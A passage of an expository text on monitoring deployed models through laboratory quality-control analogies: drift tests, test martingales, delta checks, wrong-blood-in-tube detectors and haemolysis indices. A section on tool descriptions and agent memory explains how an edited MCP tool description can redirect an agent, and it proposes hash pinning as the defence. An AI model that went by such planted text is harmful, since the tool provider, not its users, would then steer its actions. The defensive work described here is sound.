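Another approach ignores the inputs and tests whether the model has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when

L(t) > U + ε

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate before deployment, L(t) is a lower confidence bound on its error rate after t live cases, and ε is the increase the team will tolerate. If U is 12% and ε is 5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm only when there is high confidence that the live error rate exceeds 17%. The tolerance serves the same purpose as a laboratory's allowable error. This test would raise no alarm in the nursing home example, but it would eventually detect the new treatment threshold.

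Estimating a model's error rate on live data requires correct answers for a fairly large number of cases. If 20 of the first 100 labelled cases are wrong, an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 28%, which doesn't rule out an error rate below 17%. With 200 wrong out of 1,000, the interval is 17.5% to 22.5%. An interval that must stay valid however often the team checks it is wider than these.

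To save labels, Dolin and colleagues propose testing in two stages, first whether the data have changed, and only then whether performance has dropped by more than a set amount. A first stage that examines only inputs will miss concept drift, so they include a separate test for that, which also needs labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method intended to detect harmful shifts from the live inputs alone, with a controlled false alarm rate. No method of this kind could detect the new potassium threshold, because the inputs are the same before and after.

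### Bounding false alarms for as long as the model runs

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable to run once, but if a team runs it every day on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. Even a chart with 3 SD limits will eventually raise a false alarm. Some newer tests limit the probability of ever raising one, however long they run.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) relies on a *test martingale*, which is easiest to understand as a gambler's money. The method scores past cases from a sound period by how badly the model's prediction fitted the correct answer. For each new case, it calculates a p-value, roughly the share of those scores that are at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, but low values become more common if the model has become worse.

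The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the next p-value will be low. One of the bets that Prinster and colleagues use multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.05 turns 1 unit into 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 turns it into 0.55. If all p-values are equally likely, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to win. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how lucky the gambler can be:

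P(the money ever reaches c times the starting amount) ≤ 1 ÷ c

A team that raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If a fault made every p-value equal to 0.05, the money would pass 100 units after 13 cases.

The guarantee can slow detection. With this bet, the gambler typically has about 1% of the money left after 100 sound cases, and would then need about 25 such p-values to raise an alarm instead of 13. Prinster and colleagues reduce the problem by splitting the money between betting on low values, betting on high values and not betting. A team can also start new tests regularly, but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

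An ordinary test martingale also raises alarms about harmless changes, because its guarantee assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which isn't true when cases vary by season. *WATCH* describes a version that gives more weight to past cases resembling the new inputs. If a sepsis model starts to receive more young adults, for whom its predictions are already accurate, the test adapts and raises no alarm. The test does raise an alarm if patients are far older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the second shows no change in the inputs, the likely cause is concept drift.

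This solves much of the problem in principle, but it needs a correct answer for every case in the test. Its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the inputs shift. Earlier versions of the theory left out a key assumption, which Prinster and colleagues later added.

### Limits that move with the data

A simpler remedy is to recalculate the limits continually from recent data. Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022) describe *popmon*, a monitoring tool from the bank ING that offers fixed, rolling and expanding baselines. The rolling baseline uses the ten preceding periods by default, and the expanding one uses all preceding periods. If a price rises every year with inflation, a fixed baseline may raise an alarm from the trend alone, while a rolling baseline adjusts to it. Brugman and colleagues still consider a fixed baseline wise for a trained classifier, because its performance depends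 on how closely the live data resemble the training data.

Groups of language-model agents that learn from one another are an extreme case. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents, each with its own memory of questions and answers. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the correct answers to the other 10 changed from time to time. Each agent started with only some of the answers and had to ask the others for the rest.

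Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is no better than chance. Agents that favoured recent memories did much better, so a change in their behaviour was a sign of useful learning. Helm and colleagues summarised the whole group's behaviour as one number per round and plotted it on a control chart. The number repeatedly drifted below the lower limit when they fixed the limits using rounds 100 to 300, although nothing was wrong. It stayed largely within the limits when they recalculated them from the previous 200 rounds.

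The comparison rests on one plotted run, without a count of false alarms. Helm and colleagues also calculated each round's number from the entire run, including data from later rounds that a live monitor would not have. The result is still plausible, because any fixed limit will eventually flag a system that is supposed to keep changing. However, when the limits move, the baseline can gradually absorb a harmful change.

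### Faults inside the baseline

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Suppose a feature is normally missing from 2% of records, but a fault raised this to 40% on 3 of the 30 baseline days. The mean is then 5.8% and the SD 11.6 percentage points, which puts the upper 3 SD limit at 40.6%, so the same fault would not raise an alarm if it returned. The median of the 30 days is still 2%, so limits based on the median and the middle half of the values would detect the fault.

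Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI in vehicles, sensors and industrial machines for *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*. They conclude that faults in collecting or handling data may become part of the training baseline and then be hard to detect in operation. A check that compares live data with training data will miss such a fault if it is present in both.

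Retraining can spread such a fault. Shankar and colleagues describe what could happen if a new version of the Facebook app had no sound. Models retrained on data from that period would learn from corrupted audio features, and their performance would suffer again once engineers repaired the app. Testing on held-out data might not help, because those data would probably contain the same fault. When GATE looks for similar earlier days, it leaves out any that the team has marked as bad, but this works only for faults that someone has noticed.

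Deleting too many baseline values also makes the limits too narrow. If staff delete every value more than 2 SD from the mean, the remaining values have an SD about 12% too small, and new 2 SD limits reject 7.8% of sound measurements instead of 4.6%. Laboratories therefore try to delete a control result only when they have found a cause for it, such as a wrong vial, and to keep results that are merely unusual. A model team that keeps a record of incidents could apply the same rule to its baseline days.

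## Delta checks and comparison with an input's own history

Charts that combine many patients' results need wide limits because patients differ. A delta check avoids much of this variation by comparing each new result with the same patient's previous one. A creatinine of 150 μmol/L is common in a hospital, but it is surprising in a patient whose result was 70 the day before. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) reports that Nosanchuk and Gottmann proposed the method in 1974 to find specimens from the wrong patient.

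A model team can make the same comparison for any input with a history, such as a patient's record, a sensor's readings or the description of a software tool.

### Four ways to calculate a change

Hong and colleagues list four common kinds of delta check. The table applies them to a creatinine level that rises from 80 to 100 μmol/L in two days.

| Kind | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta difference | New result − previous result | 20 μmol/L |
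| Delta percent change | Difference ÷ previous result | 25% |
| Rate difference | Difference ÷ days between results | 10 μmol/L per day |
| Rate percent change | Percent change ÷ days between results | 12.5% per day |

The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* suggest absolute differences for electrolytes such as sodium, which the body keeps within a narrow range, and percentage changes for enzymes, which can vary much more. Rates of change suit tests where speed matters to the doctor, such as creatinine in acute kidney injury.

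A rise from 80 to 100 is a 25% change, but a fall from 100 to 80 is only 20%, so laboratories often set a wider percentage limit for rises. For creatinine, a hospital laboratory in Barcelona calculated limits of −25% and +40%.

The laboratory must also decide how old the previous result may be. The Croatian recommendations advise two to five days for routine chemistry tests in hospitals, because over a longer gap a change is more likely to have a cause other than a mix-up. But with a shorter window, more results have no previous result to compare against. A hospital laboratory in Ankara allowed a gap of up to a year and could still check only 67% of its creatinine results.

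### Which tests tell people apart

A delta check finds a mix-up only if the two patients' results differ by more than one patient's results normally do. The index of individuality measures how well a test meets this condition:

index of individuality = within-person variation ÷ between-person variation

Both variations are coefficients of variation. A low index means that each person's results vary little compared with the differences between people. A common rule is to use delta checks only for tests with an index below 0.6.

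The first three columns of figures in the table come from the Croatian recommendations. The last column gives the share of random swaps that a delta check would catch if its limit allowed 1% false alarms. This calculation assumes normal distributions and no measurement error.

| Test | Within-person variation | Between-person variation | Index | Swaps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean red cell volume (MCV) | 0.8% | 3.9% | 0.21 | 60% |
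| Creatinine | 4.4% | 16.2% | 0.27 | 50% |
| Haemoglobin | 2.7% | 6.2% | 0.44 | 30% |
| Potassium | 3.9% | 5.3% | 0.74 | 13% |

At an index of 0.6, the check would catch only 18% of swaps. The best single test in the table still misses four swaps in ten, because many pairs of patients have similar results.

### Why 17% of ordinary changes exceeded a 1% limit

The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest difference between two results that measurement error and normal biological variation are unlikely to explain:

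RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the coefficient of variation of the measurement, and CVi is the within-person variation. The factor √2 appears because both of the results being compared vary. Z sets the share of ordinary changes that should exceed the limit, which is 5% with a Z of 1.96 and 1% with 2.58.

For creatinine, the Ankara team behind *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* used a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7%:

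1.414 × 2.58 × √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 19.4%

The team rounded this to 19%. For one week, staff measured control samples every two hours on all four analysers to check that the method was working properly. That week, 937 of 5,484 changes (17%) exceeded the limit, instead of the intended 1%.

The main reason for the high alarm rate is that the formula's value for within-person variation (CVi), 4.7%, came from healthy volunteers. The hospital's patients included people in intensive care, transplant recipients and people with kidney disease, whose creatinine changes with illness, fluids and treatment. The alarm rate was 21% for inpatients and 15% for outpatients. The time between results also varied widely, and for a quarter of the patients it was longer than 87 days. If the changes followed a normal distribution, a 17% alarm rate would imply a within-person variation of almost 10%, about twice the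 value in the formula.

Hong and colleagues found the same problem in Korea, using 491,699 pairs of inpatient results for 17 tests. Limits meant to flag 1% of changes flagged 8.2% of creatinine pairs and 35% of glucose pairs. The hospital's existing limits, which were wider, flagged 2.1% and 2.5%.

Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the alarms by comparing the change per day with the reference change value (RCV). For cholesterol, the RCV was 23%, so two results ten days apart would have to differ by about 230% to raise an alarm. That limit would miss almost every mix-up. The study measured only how many pairs of results each rule flagged, so a lower alarm rate does not show that a rule is better.

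Most changes beyond the reference change value (RCV) are real. The formula tests whether a patient's level has probably changed, and a sample mix-up is only one of many possible reasons for a large difference between results.

### Limits taken from patients' own changes

A laboratory can also set its limits from the changes it normally sees in patients' results. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) set limits for a Barcelona hospital at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes in a year of inpatient results. These limits include the effects of illness and treatment, but by design each pair flags 10% of results.

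The limits were tested on 43 real erroneous reports, 12 from mislabelled specimens and 31 from specimens contaminated with intravenous fluid. Creatinine exceeded its limits in 10 of the 12 mislabelled specimens, potassium in 6 and MCV in 4, although MCV's low index of individuality suggests it would be the better choice. Twelve specimens are too few to rank the tests, however.

With all the limits combined, the checks caught all 43 errors. Five tests (potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin) were enough to do this. But if the tests were independent, five limits that each flag 10% of results would flag 41% of sound specimens. Related tests would produce fewer false alarms, but probably still too many for routine use. Staff had found all 43 errors in their normal review, so the experiment could not include the mix-ups that staff overlook.

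### What 49 laboratories found behind their alarms

The best field evidence comes from *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017). Forty-nine laboratories each recorded up to 100 testing episodes with at least one delta check alarm, along with what they found when they investigated the alarms. Together they recorded 6,541 alarms in 4,505 episodes.

| Testing problem | Episodes |
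|---|---|
| Interference, for example from haemolysis | 77 |
| Contamination | 62 |
| Clotting | 51 |
| Mislabelled specimen | 12 |
| Analytical error | 5 |
| Other | 27 |
| All testing problems | 234 |

The positive predictive value was therefore 5.2% for any testing problem and 0.3% for a mislabelled specimen. Staff dealt with an average of 375 alarmed episodes for each mislabelled specimen they found. The laboratories attributed 1,472 episodes to physiological changes in the patient, 1,318 to treatment and 846 to transfusions.

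These numbers may understate the problems, because staff did not investigate every alarm. Ford (2015), who interviewed Schifman and Talbert about early results, reports that laboratories took some action in just over three quarters of the episodes. The study also included only specimens that raised an alarm, so it cannot show how many mix-ups the checks missed.

The tests that best distinguish people, such as creatinine, did not raise the most useful alarms. According to Ford, laboratories found a testing problem behind 14% of the potassium alarms they investigated, but only 2.5% of the creatinine alarms. This makes sense because haemolysis and contamination can change potassium drastically, and they were much more common than mislabelling.

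A delta check also can't show which of the two specimens is wrong. The previous specimen was involved in 23.8% of the testing problems, but staff checked the current one 36 times as often. Schifman suggested that retrieving an old tube may be too much trouble.

### How often the wrong blood is in the tube

Estimates of the true rate of wrong-blood-in-tube incidents differ almost twentyfold. NHS Blood and Transplant's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2023) counted 92 in UK hospitals in one month. The number and percentage of rejected samples imply a total of about 536,000 transfusion samples, or about 17 incidents per 100,000. This rate includes only the mix-ups that someone noticed and investigated.

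*How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024) looked for hidden mix-ups by comparing the blood types of two or more specimens labelled with the same patient's name. It found 317 discrepancies per 100,000, compared with 115 known mislabelled specimens per 100,000. This was a pilot study, and blood typing misses any swap between two people with the same type.

Blood type is good for comparison because it stays the same for life, apart from rare events such as a stem cell transplant. Transfusion laboratories therefore compare each new sample's blood group with the patient's record and treat any difference as a reason to stop. According to *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026), UK hospitals reported 992 cases of wrong blood in tube in 2025, the highest number yet. Of the 719 cases with both blood groups on record, 336 could have led to a transfusion of incompatible red cells.

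Comparing a patient's blood group with an earlier record can't detect a swap between two people with the same group, and it can't be done if the patient has no earlier record. If 45% of a population had group O, 40% group A, 11% group B and 4% group AB, two random people would share a group 38% of the time.

The earlier record can also be wrong. In 58 of the 992 cases, the mix-up was in the stored sample, not the new one. In another case, a midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of a different patient with the same name and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the date of birth was wrong, assumed a clerical error and changed the stored details to fit. The laboratory discovered the mistake only because the blood group did not match the record.

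Better labels do not necessarily prevent mix-ups, because a printer can produce a perfect label for the wrong patient. In the NHS audit, hospitals with electronic labelling had half as many mislabelled samples but no fewer cases of wrong blood in tube, though few sites used such systems.

### Simulated mix-ups with single tests

Real mix-ups are too rare and too hard to confirm for most studies, so researchers simulate them by swapping results in a database. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, used about 8,000 pairs of inpatient results, taken within 96 hours of each other, for each of five chemistry tests in Calgary, Canada. They swapped 1% of the second results at random, repeated this ten times, and applied six delta checks from the literature to each test.

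| Delta check | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, rate difference | 82.8% | 50.0% |
| Creatinine, 50% change | 26.0% | 97.8% |
| Sodium, difference of 7 mmol/L | 20.4% | 97.4% |
| Potassium, 20% change | 18.6% | 93.6% |

The creatinine check with the highest sensitivity flagged half of all sound pairs. The other checks in the table caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the swaps.

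Ovens and Naugler calculated that the best delta check would have a positive predictive value of 12.1% if one specimen in 1,000 were a mix-up. But they combined the highest sensitivity in the study, 82.8%, with the highest specificity, 99.4%, which belonged to a different check. No single check came close to both, and the best predictive value at this rate is about 1.2%, for the 50% change in creatinine. The mistake inflates the best predictive value about tenfold, so correcting it strengthens the paper's conclusion that delta checks are of doubtful use for finding mix-ups.

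They also found that combining tests was hardly more sensitive than using creatinine alone. This is probably due to their choice of tests, because the other four were electrolytes, which differ little from person to person.

### Machine-learning detectors that combine several tests

A blood count is better suited because it reports several properties that are fairly specific to each patient. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, used blood counts from a German hospital, 523,844 of them after filtering. They subtracted each patient's previous values from the new ones and gave the differences to a random forest.

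The researchers simulated mix-ups by swapping the newer blood counts of patients on the same ward on the same day, until about half of the pairs of older and newer counts were mismatched. They trained the model on the first 1,269 days and tested it on the following 316. They also tried every combination of the nine values in the blood count.

MCV alone gave an AUC of 0.893. Adding the red cell distribution width, which measures how much the cells vary in size, raised it to 0.944. Using eight values raised it to 0.979, but going beyond six improved it little.

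Assuming a mix-up rate of 0.5%, Sürmeli and colleagues report that when the eight-value model catches 80% of mix-ups, 19.1% of the specimens it flags are real mix-ups (its predictive value). When it catches 50%, the predictive value is 42.3%. In 100,000 specimens with 500 mix-ups, the model would find 400 and raise about 1,700 false alarms at the first setting, or find 250 and raise about 340 at the second.

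The next table extends the calculation to other mix-up rates. The first row uses the standard alarm threshold. The study reports a predictive value of 94% for this threshold on its training data, half of which was swapped.

| Mix-ups caught | Predictive value at 50% mix-ups | At 0.5% | At 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 94% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 99% | 42% | 4% |

The right-hand column is probably the most realistic for many hospitals. In a podcast interview, *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, Farrell put the real rate at about 0.03%.

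Graham and Master's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* reports that clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia said about 20% of such alerts would have to be correct. At a rate of one mix-up in 3,500 specimens, a detector that catches 80% of mix-ups can meet this target only if it flags fewer than one in 1,000 sound specimens. The German model flagged about 17 in 1,000 at the same sensitivity.

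### Detectors on real specimens

Farrell's team tested a model for detecting specimen mix-ups on live results at a public hospital in Australia, as reported in *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of Wrong Blood* (2023). Over 22 weeks, the team ran the model on 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the laboratory's routine checks. Each week, they compared the blood group and other red cell markers of the five most suspicious specimens with those of each patient's previous specimen. Of the 110 specimens compared, 12 were mix-ups, a predictive value of 10.9%.

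The model found 12 mix-ups that the laboratory's own checks had missed. According to Farrell, it found mix-ups at six times the rate of the standard procedures. But the team tested only the five highest scores each week, so it could not measure sensitivity, and the rate of 31 mix-ups per 100,000 specimens is a minimum.

A weekly list also comes too late to stop a result from being released. For immediate alarms, Farrell proposed a strict threshold that flags 4 specimens in 10,000, with a predictive value of 60%. In a trial of this size, it would flag about 15 specimens, of which 9 would be real mix-ups. Farrell acknowledged that the threshold rests on little data. If the team chose it using the specimens it was tested on, it will probably perform worse on new ones.

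The Philadelphia team also checked its alarms by comparing the model's predictions from before and after the hospital introduced a system in which staff scan the barcodes on the patient and the tube when they draw blood. The model predicted significantly fewer mix-ups after the change. Scanning shouldn't affect real changes in patients' blood, so the drop suggests that many of the earlier predictions were correct. When Graham and Master described the work in 2025, the hospital had not yet put the detector into routine use.

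Apart from the rarity of mix-ups, there are several reasons why a detector may do worse in practice than in a simulation:

- Sürmeli and colleagues excluded specimens taken within 90 days of a transfusion. Transfusions explained 846 of the 4,505 alarmed episodes in the 49-laboratory study, so this removes a major source of false alarms.
- They also left out incomplete blood counts and pairs more than 30 days apart. A working detector must either handle these or leave them unchecked.
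- Some patients appeared in both the training and the test data, which may have made the task slightly easier.
- The supposedly correct pairs probably included some undiscovered mix-ups. The model would then learn from wrong labels, and the test would count some correct alarms as false.
- Real mix-ups are not random. The UK cases of 2025 included 48 mix-ups between a mother's blood and blood from the umbilical cord, and five involving twins. Some of these pairs are easier to tell apart than two random patients, and some are harder.

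In Farrell's earlier study *Identifying mislabelled samples*, laboratory staff correctly judged 77.8% of simulated cases, compared with 92.1% for the best model. Farrell also reports that when staff reviewed a model's predictions and made the final decision, accuracy fell back towards the level of staff working alone.

### Pooling failed delta checks to find a sustained fault

The Ankara team pooled its failed delta checks to monitor the creatinine method itself. Each patient scored +1 for a rise of more than 19%, −1 for a fall of more than 19%, and 0 otherwise. The system averaged the scores of the last 20 patients with a previous result. It raised an alarm if the average was above +35% or below −30% three times in a row.

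In normal operation, most rises and falls cancel out. But if a fault raises every result by 15%, a patient whose creatinine would have risen by 4% now exceeds the 19% limit, while very few patients fall far enough to score −1, so the sum becomes strongly positive. A single swapped specimen changes the sum by only one point, far too little to trigger an alarm.

The team divided the 5,484 results into 55 batches and added an error of +15% or −15% to each. The method detected 106 of the 110 errors (96%), and the four it missed were all upward. The median number of patients affected before the alarm was 34 for upward errors and 29 for downward ones, and the median delay was 18 minutes.

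Even without added error, 8 of the 55 batches raised an alarm. All the batches came from a single week, so this is more than one false alarm a day. The team found no analytical fault behind any of these alarms and suspected that similar patients had arrived in groups. The team also appears to have chosen the alarm limits using the same week's data, so another week might bring more false alarms or missed errors.

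The experiment changed the results of all four analysers at once. A fault in only one would take longer to detect, as with other pooled charts, so staff respond to an alarm by sorting the results by analyser. The review takes about five minutes.

Other methods measure the size of each change instead of counting failures. Lorde and colleagues describe a random forest that monitored changes in patients' counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. It detected a small bias after a median of 5 results, compared with 72 for the best conventional method.

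Charting pooled changes within each patient could also prevent some harmless alarms about a model's inputs, such as the one caused by the new nursing home in the previous section. The chart would stay much the same, because new patients have no previous value and returning patients are compared only with themselves. A faulty unit conversion would still raise an alarm, because it would change nearly every returning patient's value in the same direction.

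### Exact and statistical comparison for a model's inputs

Laboratories compare a patient's new result with earlier ones in two ways. Blood group should never change, so any difference is suspicious. Creatinine always changes a little, so the laboratory must set a limit on acceptable change and accept some false alarms and missed errors. A model's inputs also include some values that should stay fixed and others that normally vary.

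| Input | Expected change | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth, blood group, sensor serial number | None | Exact |
| Age, cumulative meter reading | In one direction only | Exact rule |
| Weight, creatinine, temperature reading | Limited | Statistical |
| Column names and units in a data batch | None without a software release | Exact |
| Averages and missing values in a data batch | Limited | Statistical |
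| Tool description, standing instructions | None without approval | Exact |
| An agent's stored notes | Frequent additions | Exact for old entries, statistical for new ones |

Exact checks take few resources and need no baseline period, so it makes sense to use them wherever possible. A team can often replace an input that varies with one that should stay constant. For example, it can check a patient's date of birth instead of their age.

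The laboratory error rates do not apply to these inputs. The proposals below for single records, tool descriptions and agent memory are reasoned from laboratory practice and have no measured detection or false alarm rates. Some measurements exist for data batches, such as the tests of GATE in the previous section.

### A record against the same person's or device's history

Suppose a hospital model receives a weight of 181 for a patient who weighed 82 kg last week. A plausibility check would accept the value, because some people weigh 181 kg. A delta check would detect the error by comparing the value with the previous one. The new value is 2.2 times the old one, and there are 2.2 pounds in a kilogram, which suggests that the weight was entered in pounds.

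To choose which fields to compare, a team can calculate an index of individuality for each field from its own data. Limits based on the normal changes in those data, such as the Barcelona limits, are safer than limits from healthy volunteers or a formula. The team can then swap records between patients from the same ward and day and count how many swaps the check catches. The test data should contain mix-ups at a realistic rate, because almost any detector would look useful on a dataset with half its records swapped.

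When each field has its own limits, false alarms add up across fields, as they do on control charts. A single score that combines the changes, such as Hotelling's T² or the output of a random forest trained on swaps, avoids this.

More seriously, sudden changes often matter clinically. A patient whose creatinine doubles overnight may be one the model should warn about, and a check that withholds every such record from the model will remove many of the most important cases. In the 49-laboratory study, real changes in patients were far more common than testing problems, and there is no reason to expect the opposite for a hospital model.

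For sensors, too little change can also indicate a fault. A broken thermometer may keep sending its last reading, which a normal delta check would accept. If a working thermometer reports ten different values about equally often, and successive readings are independent, the chance of six identical readings in a row is about 1 in 100,000. Real readings usually resemble the previous ones, so the team would need to check past data to see how long runs of identical readings normally last.

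New patients, customers and devices have no history to compare against. The team could apply stricter checks of other kinds to them or accept that delta checks don't cover them, but it should not count a missing comparison as a pass.

### A data batch against the previous batch

A team can compare each day's data with the day before. The first step checks that the columns, data types, units and permitted codes match exactly, unless someone has announced a change. This would find a renamed column before the model used it. The second step compares quantities that vary, such as averages and the share of missing values.

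Comparing only consecutive batches can miss a slow change. Suppose a model receives 400 records a day and a field is missing from 10% of them. The difference between two days then has an SD of about 2 percentage points, so a 3 SD limit is about 6 points. If a fault raises the missing share by 1 point a day, the share reaches 40% in a month, yet no single day's change is likely to trigger an alarm.

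A check that compares each day's batch with the previous day's raises an alarm only on the first day of a sudden fault, because the faulty batch then becomes the next day's comparison. If the engineer on duty dismisses that alarm, there may not be another until someone repairs the fault. Also comparing each batch with a fixed, approved one avoids this, though the fixed batch will need occasional updates.

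### Tool descriptions and stored memory

An agent learns what a software tool does, and what information the tool needs, from a text description. The language model reads this description as part of its input, so adding a sentence to it can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the server that offers the tool supplies the description, so the server's operator can change the text after a team has approved it.

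*Pinning* means tying the agent to the approved version. It works as follows:

1. A reviewer reads the full description, including the names and explanations of all the tool's parameters.
2. The system stores the approved text and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash has 256 bits, and changing one character produces a completely different value.
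3. Each time the agent connects, the system calculates the hash of the current description and compares it with the stored one.
4. If they differ, the system blocks the tool until a reviewer has compared the two texts and approved the new one.

Before calculating the hash, the system should put the data fields in a fixed order, because the server may send them in a different order each time. It should leave the text unchanged, since spaces and invisible characters can affect what the model reads.

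Pinning will detect practically any change in the text, important or not, because the chance that two different texts have the same SHA-256 hash is negligible. If an agent uses 40 tools and each provider edits its description six times a year, reviewers will see 240 alarms a year. If one of these edits is harmful, the positive predictive value for harmful changes is 0.4%, about the same as for mislabelled specimens in the 49 laboratories. The reviewer's task is easier than the laboratory's, though, because the reviewer can see exactly what changed.

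Pinning also has blind spots like those of the blood group check. It provides no protection when a tool has no approved version, and it cannot detect a change that leaves the description the same, such as new server code that returns different results. If the approved description was already harmful, pinning preserves it.

An agent's stored memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change. A hash check on the whole memory would raise an alarm after almost every task. The team can instead separate the parts that should stay the same, such as standing instructions and approved facts, and check those against saved hashes. In a log of past events, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it. New entries can still be added at the end, but if an old entry is changed, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one.

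The new entries need a statistical check, such as how many notes the agent adds or how much they differ in content from earlier ones. This check provides much weaker evidence, because a false note can be short and look ordinary, and a legitimate new task may produce many unusual notes.

The agent must not be able to edit the approved versions or their hashes. Otherwise it could change the stored record to match the new information, as the midwife did.

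## Screening single specimens and single inputs

Delta checks and pinned tool descriptions require an earlier record for comparison, and a new patient or a newly found web page has none. Laboratories therefore also examine each specimen on its own, especially for haemolysis, the fault they record most often.

### What the analyser measures

Normal serum is a clear, pale yellow liquid. Burst red cells turn it pink or red, bilirubin turns it dark yellow, and fat makes it cloudy. The analyser shines light through the serum and measures its absorbance (how much light it blocks) at several wavelengths. It uses these readings to calculate three indices, one each for haemolysis (burst red cells), icterus (bilirubin) and lipaemia (fat).

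Ishiguro, Nishioka and colleagues (2023), in *Determination of the Optimal Wavelength of the Hemolysis Index Measurement*, give the formula for one Japanese analyser:

haemolysis index = 440.54 × (B − 0.8967 × A)

B is the absorbance at 571 nm, where haemoglobin absorbs strongly, minus the absorbance at 596 nm. A is the same kind of difference at 658 and 694 nm, and corrects for cloudiness. The team compared four choices of wavelength for B on 3,890 patients' specimens. Bilirubin and fat had little effect at 571 nm, but one or both distorted each of the other three. Roche's analysers use nearly the same pair, 570 and 600 nm, according to *Time as a significant factor in the release of potassium*.

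Haemolysis raises potassium because red cells hold far more of it than the surrounding fluid. Ishiguro and colleagues cite a cell-to-fluid ratio of 22.7 for potassium, 40 for AST and 160 for LDH, an enzyme that rises with tissue damage. Red cells contain roughly 33,000 mg of haemoglobin per decilitre, so serum with 100 mg/dL of haemoglobin is about 0.3% cell contents, enough to raise a potassium of 4 mmol/L by about 0.3 mmol/L. In 9,173 patients' specimens, they measured a rise of 0.41 mmol/L per 100 mg/dL of haemoglobin, and other studies found 0.3 to 0.5.

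### A separate limit for each test

The same specimen can be unusable for one test and fine for another. In *Determination of hemolysis index thresholds for biochemical tests*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) show how a laboratory can set a limit for each test. They used syringes to damage blood from 40 volunteers to five degrees, then plotted the error in each of 28 tests against the haemolysis index. A test's limit is the index at which its error reaches the allowable total error. Haemolysis had a clinically significant effect on only 10 of the 28 tests.

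The table compares the rise estimated from the ratios above with the limits at La Paz University Hospital in Madrid. *Reducing hemolysis in emergency departments* (Sufrate-Vergara, Prieto Arribas and colleagues, 2026) lists these limits.

| Test | Estimated error at 100 mg/dL of haemoglobin | Madrid withholds the result above |
|---|---|---|
| LDH | +48% | 100 mg/dL |
| AST | +12% | 200 mg/dL |
| Potassium | +7% | 200 mg/dL |
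| Creatinine | Falsely low; size not estimated | 500 mg/dL |

*When Hemolysis Misleads* reports the same order for the enzymes in children's blood. At the mildest of five grades of haemolysis, LDH rose by 90% on average and AST by 38%.

In four ordinary weeks, the Madrid laboratory withheld about 5% of the emergency department's results for these tests. Between 16% and 19% of the specimens had an index above 100 mg/dL, so the laboratory would have withheld more than three times as many results if it had used a single limit at that level.

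The Madrid data also suggest that the alarms were mostly right. In ordinary weeks, about half of all potassium results above the normal range came from specimens over the limit. The department then spent one week using tubes with a weaker vacuum, which damage fewer cells. The share of specimens above 100 mg/dL fell below 6%, and the share of high potassium results fell from 5–7% to 2.7%. The trial covered only one week in one department, but the patients' true potassium is unlikely to have changed that much.

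The limits are less certain. A specimen just under Madrid's potassium limit could read 0.8 mmol/L too high, based on the figure from Ishiguro and colleagues. Abbott's limit for its Alinity analyser is 125 mg/dL, while the maker of the GEM Premier 7000, a bedside whole-blood analyser, uses 116 mg/dL. Nobody has standardised the index, so even equal values from two analysers may not mean the same thing.

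In *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection*, Pighi, Salvagno and colleagues (2025) tested the GEM limit on blood from 18 volunteers, which they pushed through a fine needle up to five times. The limit caught 89% of the specimens whose potassium had risen by more than 7.4%, with no false alarms. But the volunteers were healthy, with none of the jaundice or fatty serum that can disturb the index. *The Sysmex CS-5100 coagulation analyzer offers comparable analytical performance* tested a clotting analyser's index on real specimens that staff had picked out as haemolysed. The index flagged 32 of the 33 specimens with more than 50 mg/dL of haemoglobin, and three with less.

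Jaundice can hide haemolysis. In *Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia*, Bozkurt Yavuz and Tüner (2026) mixed patients' serum in known proportions and found that a bilirubin of 171 μmol/L nearly halved a low haemolysis index. If a jaundiced patient's index reads 90 mg/dL, the true value may be above 160, and a limit of 125 would fail to flag the falsely high potassium result. Fat also lowers the haemolysis index, by 10% to 30%. They propose rules for interpreting the three indices together and sending doubtful combinations to an expert, but they tested only one make of analyser.

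The index also doesn't show where the cells burst. In some diseases red cells break up inside the patient's blood vessels, in which case the high potassium may be real.

### Impossible values and inconsistent results

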